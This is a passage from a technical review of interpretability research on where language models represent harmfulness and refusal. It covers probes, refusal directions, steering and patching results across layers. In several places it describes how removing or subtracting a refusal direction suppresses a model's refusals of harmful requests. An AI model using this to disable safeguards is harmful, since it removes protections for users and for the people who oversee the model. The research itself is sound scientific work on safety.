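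Shah and colleagues then combined the 55 probes, taking the highest score for each prompt, and tested them on 100 harmful requests from another dataset, HarmBench, and 100 school mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell to 65% for the attention update and 60% for the residual stream, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy now varied with depth, and the five best layers for the attention update were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24. Near the bottom and top of the network, the probes classified many more of the harmful requests as safe. In Qwen-2-7B, accuracy on held-out data was also high, but the probes missed far more of the HarmBench requests.

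Some of the probes had clearly learned accidental associations. When the researchers scored individual words, the layer-16 weapons probe gave "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman" scores above 0.9. Such errors are to be expected with only ten harmful prompts per probe.

An exploratory study of the open model OLMo 3 7B found harm easiest to read at layer 15 of 32. At that layer, the researchers computed difference-in-means directions for seven categories of harm at 39 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. Steering the finished model with directions from the earliest checkpoints often made it incoherent. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed its refusal rate modestly, and those from after the start of chat training changed it much more. Adding a direction to strengthen the harm signal could push refusals close to 100%, but subtracting one reduced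 them only a little from the usual 31%.

The findings differ on whether models represent all kinds of harm in the same way. Shah and colleagues found that at all but one layer, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation among their 55 probes, measured by squared length. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. In OLMo, the directions for violence, financial crime and drugs stayed close together throughout training, while the one for privacy violations stayed apart. Shah and colleagues' result may come partly from their safe examples. All 55 probes had to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions, so a direction that picked out Alpaca's style would have helped all of them.

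*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far activations extend along a harm direction at each layer, using 500 randomly chosen prompts. The average for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless ones stayed within one standard deviation of zero. This fits a gradual build-up, but the final layer may not separate the prompts best, because activations tend to grow in magnitude as each layer adds to the residual stream, and the scatter around the averages may grow too.

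*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared every layer of four base models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests use the same alarming words. The table shows the median of the layers it selected, next to those from Shah and colleagues.

| Source | Model | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 11, 12, 16, 19, 24 of 32 | 0.34–0.75 |
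| *Linear Probes Transfer* | Llama-3.1-8B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| *Linear Probes Transfer* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 |
| *Linear Probes Transfer* | Qwen2.5-32B | 43 of 64 | 0.67 |
| *Linear Probes Transfer* | Qwen2.5-14B | 40 of 48 | 0.83 |

The exact layers are uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer varied between 12 and 23 depending on which prompts were in the training set. Still, when the test prompts are of a different kind from the training prompts, the best layers are mostly between the middle of the network and about two-thirds of the way up. This is well above the first few layers, where Zhou and colleagues already had over 95% accuracy.

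### Tone and alarming words

In the OLMo study, a probe for harm reached an AUROC of around 0.9 before training, when the network's weights were still random. An untrained network has learned nothing about harm, so the probe must have been using differences in wording that a random transformation preserves. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at some early checkpoints, but it stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy.

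The researchers then used the sentences from *False Sense of Security*, described in the previous section, in which a question about making a bomb becomes one about making bread. With sentence structure matched, the random network scored near chance and AUROC rose as training progressed, as one would expect if the model learns something about harm. This result also makes the choice of layer 15 less certain, because the researchers had selected it with the easier test.

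Another forum study argues that a supposed harm direction mostly reflects grammar. It tested nine models on 80 sentences, each a command or a statement on a harmful or neutral topic. One set of four contained a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a factual statement about each. On average, the difference between commands and statements accounted for 64% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for topic. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

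This is good evidence about that particular direction, which came from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", but weaker evidence about harm probes, because those phrases don't concern the harmfulness of a request. The study also tried a second direction, computed from pairs of harmful and neutral commands, and grammar dominated that one as well. But the method finds how the pairs differ most from one another, so it can miss what they have in common. The study also averaged activations over the whole sentence, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the reading depends heavily on the token. The study still shows that a benchmark made up entirely of commands cannot establish whether a probe responds to danger or to being told to do something.

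In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues found that probes from deeper layers handled unfamiliar data only modestly better than probes from earlier layers. If early layers held only wording and later ones held meaning, the improvement should be much larger. They trained the probes on Alpaca instructions and one set of harmful prompts, then tested them on new prompts from the same sources and on AdvBench, an unfamiliar set that contains only harmful requests.

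| Model | Test data | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | same sources | 97.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| | AdvBench | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | same sources | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| | AdvBench | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The figures for AdvBench look worse than guessing, but with no harmless prompts in the set they depend entirely on where the threshold lies.

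XSTest tests the objection about alarming words more directly. Its 250 safe prompts come in ten types, such as figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings. Its 200 unsafe prompts reuse the same alarming words for contrast. For example, a safe prompt about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Wang and colleagues tried their probes on only the safe prompts, and the probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of them.

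*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gets a more favourable result by training on XSTest itself. In each round, it held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, used the remaining prompts to choose the layer and train the probe, and tested the probe on the held-out prompts. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the four models, compared with 0.73 for the best of several classifiers that used only the text and 0.68 for one that counted single words. These were base models reading raw text, so neither safety training nor a chat template can explain the result.

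The two findings are compatible because only the second set of probes was trained on data in which alarming words did not predict harmfulness. Those probes relied on another signal, so the activations must contain more than vocabulary. It is less clear whether that signal is harmfulness in general. On OR-Bench, a benchmark by different authors, the XSTest probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 0.03, small enough to be chance. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they struggled specifically with harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest also transferred poorly, catching only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

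Models separate harmful requests from ordinary ones much better when asked directly. Wang and colleagues had three chat models label prompts as safe or unsafe, and the models correctly labeled at least 96% of the harmful prompts and nearly all of the ordinary ones. The two sets of prompts are easy to tell apart by wording, so the result is not strong evidence of understanding. But it suggests that asking the model about a request could bring out information that a probe on the request alone misses.

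In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and placed the probe at the instruction's last token. They trained the probe on all but one of 13 datasets and tested it on the one left out. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by nearly 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.03 in Gemma-4-12B. It made little difference in Qwen3.5-9B, where scores were already high. Asking the model to read the message carefully had almost no effect on the average.

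However, telling the model to sort messages into unexplained classes called "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming the real classes. The request to classify evidently makes malicious inputs easier to separate even when it doesn't mention malice, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness. They report the clearest signal about two-thirds of the way through the network, but the layer they list for Llama-3.1-8B is 31, the last or second-to-last of its 32 layers.

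## The refusal direction and the layers it comes from

A refusal direction is a direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses. The idea in this form comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one, adding a single vector made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing that vector's direction suppressed its refusals of harmful ones.

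To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and every post-instruction token, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. This gives 90 candidate vectors for Gemma 2B and 400 for Llama-3 70B. They kept one vector per model, and the layer it came from depends heavily on how they chose the vector.

### Choosing one vector per model

Generating full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they estimated the tendency to refuse from the model's first word. Each family opens its refusals in a characteristic way. Gemma, for example, usually begins with "I", as in "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability that the model gives to such opening words, the refusal score is

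$$s = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A score of 0 means an even chance of opening with a refusal, 2 means about 88%, and −2 about 12%.

Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 new harmful requests and 32 new harmless ones. They chose the vector whose removal lowered the average score on harmful requests the most, provided that it met three conditions:

1. Adding the vector raised the average score on harmless requests above 0.
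2. Removing its direction barely changed the model's first-word probabilities on harmless requests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, had to be below 0.1.
3. The vector came from the first 80% of the layers.

The limit on depth excludes directions that only represent words. Removing a direction close to the unembedding could prevent the model from writing "I" or "As", however it had interpreted the request. The chosen direction does not seem to work this way in Llama-3 8B. With the direction removed, the model could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to.

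### The chosen layers

The table lists the 13 layers from shallowest to deepest. Layer numbers start at 0, and each vector comes from the start of its layer, so "12 of 32" means 12 layers had already run. Token positions count back from the end of the prompt.

| Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | −1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | −5 |
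| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | −5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | −1 |
| **Gemma 2B (median)** | **10 of 18** | **0.56** | **−2** |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | −1 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | −1 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | −1 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | −5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | −1 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | −1 |

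Nine of the 13 models fall between 0.44 and 0.65. The three biggest models, which all have 80 layers, fall well outside that range, with vectors from layers 21, 25 and 62. The token also varies. Nine vectors come from the last position of the prompt, while those of both Llama-3 models come from the marker that closes the user's turn.

Arditi and colleagues chose vectors by their effect on the output, not by how well they separate the two kinds of request, so these numbers don't identify the first layer where the difference is readable. A probe might separate the requests at much earlier layers, as the harm classifiers of Zhou and colleagues did.

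The rule excluded the last fifth of the network, so the numbers are not the last effective layers either. In Qwen 72B, the direction came from layer 62, the second-highest layer the rule allowed, and a later one might have scored better. The removal test covered every layer, so it also gives little evidence of where a model uses the direction. For that test, the layer number is only the place where Arditi and colleagues measured the vector.

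Sometimes few candidate vectors meet the selection conditions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) applied the same procedure to Qwen2.5-7B and found only one combination of layer and token that could induce refusals without large side effects. In Llama-3 70B, the vector that Arditi and colleagues chose raised the average score on harmless requests to just 0.126, equivalent to a 53% probability of refusal, so it only just qualified.

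Researchers who use different prompts or criteria get different layers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose layer 14 for Qwen 7B, whereas Arditi and colleagues had chosen layer 17. For Llama-3 8B, they used layer 12 to remove the direction but layer 16 to add it. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies emotional wording that makes models refuse harmless requests, selects the layer where a probe best distinguishes refusals from answers.

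*Refusal Steering* (2025) measures how closely activations along a refusal direction correlate with the strength of a model's refusals. In Qwen3-Next-80B, the correlation peaked at 0.835 at layer 42 of 48, a relative depth of 0.88. The 80% rule would have excluded that layer. The paper takes this result as confirmation that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers, but a correlation shows only where refusal is readable.

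It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might stand for "harm" or "danger", and Zhao and colleagues later found a separate direction for harmfulness. With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused a request for three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This seems more like a mistaken judgement of harm than a mere tendency to refuse.

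In four base models, activations on harmful prompts already lined up with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, but activations on harmless prompts did not. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training repurposes an existing direction. However, Joad and colleagues cite work showing that base models often refuse, which makes this finding less clear evidence for a harm direction.

### One direction or several

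Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal does not depend on a single direction. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to train vectors that would induce refusals when added, suppress them when removed, and otherwise leave answers to harmless requests alone. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. Such a region is a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

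The $b_i$ are $N$ mutually perpendicular vectors, and the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative weights. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more directions inside the cone had only a weak effect, especially in smaller models.

Several directions could still belong to one mechanism, even if they are at right angles. Removing one direction $v$ from an activation doesn't change the amount of a perpendicular direction $r$ at that layer. But a later layer may respond to $v$ by writing $r$ into the residual stream, in which case removing $v$ early also weakens $r$ later. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect and therefore introduced a stricter test. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent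 if, at every layer $l$ under consideration,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda)$$

and the same holds with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ exchanged. In words, removing either direction throughout the network leaves the other as strongly present as before.

They found several directions that approximately meet this test and still affect refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several independent directions together had more effect than removing one, but combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers did not help. This suggests that the vectors from different layers are largely versions of the same signal. If so, the choice between neighbouring layers may matter less than the table implies.

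The cones are weak evidence about depth, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained their vectors at the layer that the older method had selected. They also used the older direction to generate the example answers for training, which may have biased the search towards related mechanisms. Still, if refusal has several independent components, a probe along one direction can miss the others, so its failure at an early layer would not show that refusal is unreadable there.

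Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of request that a model might decline for different reasons, including help with crimes, unfinished questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each kind, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 such requests and 32 that the model should answer. In Gemma-2-9B, vectors for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Vectors from different samples of the same kind had an average cosine above 0.95, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the lower cosines between kinds.

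Two vectors with a cosine of about 0.5 can share a large component. For example, each vector could be the sum of two parts of equal length, one common to all kinds and one specific to its own kind, with all these parts at right angles. Any two vectors would then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, and adding either would also add the common part.

Joad and colleagues tested steering on a set of requests where each model originally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the strengths they report, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. Differences between directions would be hard to see with refusal rates so close to 100%, but the researchers found a similar trade-off at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for unfinished questions in Qwen 7B, which had essentially no effect, leaving refusals at about 50%.

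The choice of direction had more influence on the reason given for refusing. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person always produced refusals that cited being an AI, while most safety directions produced warnings about harm. The pattern was weaker in the other models, and in Llama and Qwen the direction from those questions most often produced warnings about harm.

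When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models largely stopped giving safety refusals but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories, so the kinds of refusal overlap only partly. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few. The steering experiments used one or two selected layers per model, so they don't show whether all kinds of refusal develop at the same depth.

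Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two kinds of refusal at three depths in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. One set of prompts requested harmful content, and the other asked about the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. At each depth, the researchers switched off the 250 autoencoder features most closely associated with each kind of refusal. A second model then rated how fully the answers complied, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows the average increase in this rating.

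| Layer | Relative depth | Harmful requests | Questions about the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | 0.48 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | 0.74 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

Khindkar and Povarova interpret the different profiles as evidence for two separate mechanisms, but this evidence is thin because each group has only 10 to 20 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the system-prompt questions at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to 0.55, so there may be no effect. The result for harmful requests at layer 20 is firmer, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.50, and the contrast with layer 9 fits the mid-network depths that Arditi and colleagues found in the older Gemma models.

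Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-request direction at layer 20 to questions about the system prompt, which the model already refused. It still refused most of them, but words and phrases about danger or illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16. The direction therefore carries information about how to refuse as well as whether to refuse.

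The same experiment makes it harder to identify the last layer at which an intervention works. It tested adding directions at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31, and only at layer 20 did answers stay coherent at every strength. A strength that left answers coherent at layer 20 turned every answer into nonsense at layer 31. An intervention at a late layer can therefore fail because it breaks the model, even if the decision to refuse could still be changed there.

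### The same direction in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the English prompts of Arditi and colleagues into 13 languages and compared the resulting refusal directions. Directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai all affected refusals in the other languages, and directions from different languages were roughly parallel. The shared signal therefore can't consist of particular English words, although the translated prompts still have the same topics and often similar phrasing.

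In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between languages peaked around layer 12. Wang and colleagues took the direction from around that layer in one language and compared it with difference vectors from every layer in another. A vector usually resembles others from nearby layers more than those from distant layers, so a peak near layer 12 is to be expected and doesn't independently confirm that the layer is special. The high similarity at the peak is more informative than the peak's location.

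Refusal can be easier to read in one language than in another, even when the languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well harmful requests separate from harmless ones. The score is near 1 when each point lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. At the layer where they extracted the direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. The gap was much smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where English scored 0.31 and the other three between 0.28 and 0.29. The first layer where refusal is readable in English may therefore be too early for another language, and a threshold set on English prompts may not work for that language.

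Yoruba is a partial exception to the shared pattern. Without any intervention, the three main models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues point out that a model has to recognize harm before it can refuse on that basis, and they say their analysis concerns what happens after that recognition. A model might therefore have a working refusal direction that harmful requests in some languages do not activate strongly enough.

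### Redundancy across layers

A small replication posted on a forum in 2026 tested whether the layer that supplies the best direction is necessary for refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction from layer 12 had the strongest effect, and this is also the layer Arditi and colleagues chose for Llama-3 8B. The experimenter then intervened on every layer, using each layer's own direction, and repeated this with layer 12 left out. The effect on refusals was practically the same. Layer 12 is therefore a good place to measure the direction, but an intervention doesn't have to include it.

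The replication left only layer 12 out of the intervention, which is too limited a test to support the experimenter's conclusion that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. Whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 13, where the intervention can remove it. The result would look the same whether many layers contributed to refusal independently or one signal persisted through many layers. The replication also did not test whether each of the other layers is necessary.

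Some evidence suggests that several layers contribute to refusal. In their study of over-refusal, Maskey and colleagues got better results by steering Llama-3.1-8B across several middle and late layers than by steering only at layer 30, the most prominent one in their analysis. Wollschläger and colleagues found no benefit from combining difference vectors from several layers, but they were already removing each direction throughout the network. Steering only at layer 30 doesn't affect the layers before it, so the two results are compatible.

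Redundancy also appears among individual neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of selecting the neurons most relevant to refusal. In four models, of all the neurons that at least one method placed in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were chosen by both, compared with about 0.5% for random selections. Yet either method's selection was enough to install refusals. Finding one set of components that can produce refusal therefore doesn't rule out others, and the same caution applies to the layer that scores best in a search.

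## How a judgement of harm turns into a refusal

A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes could easily read the political sensitivity of a question from the middle layers of four models, yet the models' responses in Chinese included propaganda, evasion, accurate answers and refusals. Something after the judgement selects the response. Zhao and colleagues found representations of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens, and Weng and colleagues look for a similar division within each layer, between the attention update and the MLP update.

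The study covered 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and the instruct model its developers made from it by post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some of them.

### Scoring each update

The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar sentence structure, so a probe cannot easily separate them by phrasing. Weng and colleagues trained their probes on 70 pairs and tested them on another 30. Besides the updates themselves, they probed the residual stream before and after each one. In the notation of the first section, $x^{(l)}$ is the stream entering layer $l$ and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the stream after the attention update. The gain in separability from each update is then

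$$\delta_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} = \text{AUROC}[\tilde{x}^{(l)}] - \text{AUROC}[x^{(l)}], \qquad \delta_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)} = \text{AUROC}[x^{(l+1)}] - \text{AUROC}[\tilde{x}^{(l)}]$$

To measure support for refusal, they applied the logit lens and compared two lists of eight words. The refusal list $R$ includes "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the compliance list $C$ includes "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step". If $z_w(x)$ is the score that the lens gives to word $w$, the refusal evidence score is

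$$\text{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

This is the logarithm of the total probability of the refusal words divided by that of the compliance words. At a score of 0 the two lists are equally likely, and at 2 the refusal words are about seven times as likely. The refusal writing score of an update is the change it makes to this evidence:

$$\text{RWS}_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} = \text{RES}(\tilde{x}^{(l)}) - \text{RES}(x^{(l)}), \qquad \text{RWS}_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)} = \text{RES}(x^{(l+1)}) - \text{RES}(\tilde{x}^{(l)})$$

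Finally, Weng and colleagues subtract the average writing score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones and call the result ΔRWS. Suppose an MLP update raises refusal evidence from 1 to 4 on harmful prompts and from −3 to −2 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are 3 and 1, so ΔRWS is 2.

Each update starts where the previous one stopped, so these changes add up. At a template token, where every prompt has the same embedding, the sum of ΔRWS over all updates exactly equals the gap in final refusal evidence between harmful and harmless prompts. If a model learns to open its answers to harmful requests with refusing words, ΔRWS must therefore rise in at least one update, and the experiment can show which updates and at what depth.

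### What attention and MLP updates contribute

Averaged over layers, probes on the attention update had a higher AUROC than probes on the MLP update in all 36 models, and the gap was widest in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates to the residual stream also made harm easier to read from the stream, whereas adding MLP updates left harm about as readable as before or slightly less so. The MLP updates did contain information about harm, but that information may already have been in the stream.

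Probes on the attention updates usually scored highest further up the model. Counting layers from 0, Weng and colleagues found that the best were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 18 to 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and 25 to 28 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Qwen3-14B was an outlier, and its best layers were the last two of 40.

In all 18 instruct models, the MLPs contributed more in total to the refusal signal than attention did, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network.

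Post-training did not systematically make harm more readable, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that base models already separate harmful requests. It increased total MLP writing in all 18 pairs and attention writing in 12 of them. The table shows how the writing changed.

| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
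| Negative MLP writing per unit of positive | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative attention writing per unit of positive | 1.66 | 1.20 |

In the base models, MLP updates that opposed refusal largely offset those that favoured it, and post-training removed much of this cancellation. Attention updates still opposed refusal slightly more than they favoured it.

### Whether the score favours late layers

If a middle layer represents a coming refusal in some form other than the words "Sorry" or "cannot", the logit lens will miss it and attribute the refusal entirely to a later MLP that only puts it into words. Late layers might therefore score highest regardless of which layer determines the refusal.

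Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 control lists of random words, each the same size as the refusal vocabulary. After post-training, positive MLP writing was 4.20 times as strong for the refusal vocabulary as for the median control, up from 1.10 times before. For attention, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 1.63. The MLPs are therefore not just making large changes to every word. But these ratios combine all the layers, so they can't be used to answer an objection about depth. Three alternative lists of refusing and complying words also showed writing mostly in late layers, but the researchers used the same lens for all of them.

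The base models provide better evidence that the lens does not make every model look late. Their last quarter of layers contributed 23% of positive MLP writing, about what an even spread would give. However, the researchers measured instruct models in their chat format and base models at the end of the plain input. When they gave both models in six base-instruct pairs the same plain text and measured at the same token, most of the shift towards late layers disappeared.

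| Pair | Total MLP writing, base | Total MLP writing, instruct | Last-quarter share, base | Last-quarter share, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Total writing still rose in every pair, but the share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two. The jump from 23% to 64% therefore applies to instruct models in their usual chat format and is not a general effect of post-training on the layers.

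Patching avoids the problem because the researchers can read the result at the final layer, where the lens gives the model's own output. Weng and colleagues replaced the attention updates at the last position of a harmless prompt with those from its harmful counterpart, in the layers where harm was most readable. This made the model more likely to refuse. They then repeated the patch and reset the MLP updates in a few later layers to their original values. If those MLPs turn the judgement of harm into a refusal, resetting them should undo the effect. The table gives the number of refusals on 100 harmless prompts.

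| Model | Attention layers patched | MLP layers reset | No patch | Patch | Patch and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–13 of 32 | 14–18 | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18–21 of 36 | 21–23 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25–28 of 48 | 32–35 | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three models, resetting the MLPs removed most of the refusals the patch had added, and 64%, 65% and 82% of the patch's effect on the final refusal evidence. In a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the patch had not changed the number of refusals, and resetting the MLPs removed only 19% of its effect on the final refusal evidence.

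A further test on new prompts compared resetting MLP updates with resetting attention updates at the same layers. Resetting MLP updates removed between 27% and 83% of the effect in the three models. Resetting attention updates removed 19% in Gemma-4-12B and increased the effect in the other two. This is good evidence that MLPs after the middle layers do much of the computation that turns a judgement of harm into a refusal.

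It is weaker evidence for the last quarter of the network, because every MLP layer in the table lies below that quarter. The selection rule picked out the earliest sustained refusal writing after the attention layers. For comparison, Weng and colleagues reset a random set of later MLPs in each model. In Qwen3-8B, that set was layers 32, 33 and 35, at the top of the network, and resetting them removed about 30% of the effect, against 65% to 69% for layers 21 to 23. One random draw is limited evidence, and resetting a middle layer also changes what the top layers compute. Still, the result fits a division in which middle layers convert a judgement of harm into a tendency to refuse and late layers turn that tendency into words.

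*How Alignment Routes* attributes more of the conversion to attention. It traces the start of the process in Qwen3-8B mainly to a single attention head in layer 17, just below the layers that Weng and colleagues patched. This head, which acts as a gate, contributes little directly to the output and cannot produce a refusal alone, but later heads amplify its signal. The two accounts are compatible if heads in the same layer have opposing effects, since Weng and colleagues measured only the combined attention update.

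### When the words of a refusal appear

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, show that the words of a refusal can become readable only in late layers. They applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0. All 17 began "I'm sorry, but I". At the position where the model predicts "sorry", that word ranked first in none of the refusals before layer 22 (a relative depth of 0.79), in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. Howard and colleagues caution that this does not identify a causal decision point. The model had also already written "I'm", so the measurement describes the completion of an apology that was under way.

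In the same model, a linear readout at the last token of the prompt distinguished ten categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, from the earliest layers. Its average AUROC was 0.90 at layer 0 and 0.94 at layer 22.

Howard and colleagues also trained probes at the last token of the prompt to predict whether seven models would refuse. The AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996, and they conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. This is true of token position, since the probe needs only the prompt. But the result doesn't show that the refusal forms at an earlier layer than its wording, because the best layer for the probe in Qwen2.5-7B was also layer 22. Roughly half the training prompts were harmful and half harmless, so much of the accuracy could also come from detecting harm in the prompt.

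*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) places the refusal later. It translates a medical model's internal state at each token into text and searches that text for safety concerns and refusals. In 11 of the 14 cases that the model went on to refuse, concerns appeared while it was still reading the request. They appeared in none of the 20 harmless controls. Signs of refusal were largely absent until the answer began. In cases where the model complied, the same concerns appeared but no refusal formed. The paper infers that the model commits to refusing only during generation. But a verbal description can leave out information that a probe would find, and with so few cases the timing is uncertain.

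A refusal that is readable at the end of the prompt may also fail to happen, because models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Howard and colleagues took prompts that each model refused when it always picked the most likely word, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 2, which is unusually high. On average, 91.9% of the answers were still refusals, but between 15% and 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. For these prompts, the activations at the end of the prompt determined only how likely a refusal was.

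### How late an intervention can work

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested interventions at several depths in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Every layer except layer 0 replaces the MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of 128 small networks, and sends each token through only a few of them.

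Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm direction for each of six languages from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The directions were clearest in the middle of the network, where they also pointed nearly the same way. At layer 11, the directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another, and the English direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with them. The model refuses less reliably in the Indian languages, and Kompella and Mahajan conclude that this is not because it fails to detect harm. Detection may still be part of the problem, since the English direction was about one and a half times as long as the others and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

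To find what changes when the model refuses, they subtracted the average activation in compliant answers from the average in refusals, at the point where the model gives its verdict. This refusal change was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The angle alone proves little, because the two directions came from different tokens, as did those that Zhao and colleagues compared.

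Steering gives better evidence of how the judgement of harm and the refusal are connected. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful prompts that the model had answered and added the harm direction at one layer for every token the model generated.

| Layer | Relative depth | Answers turned into refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 14 | 0.74 | 29% |

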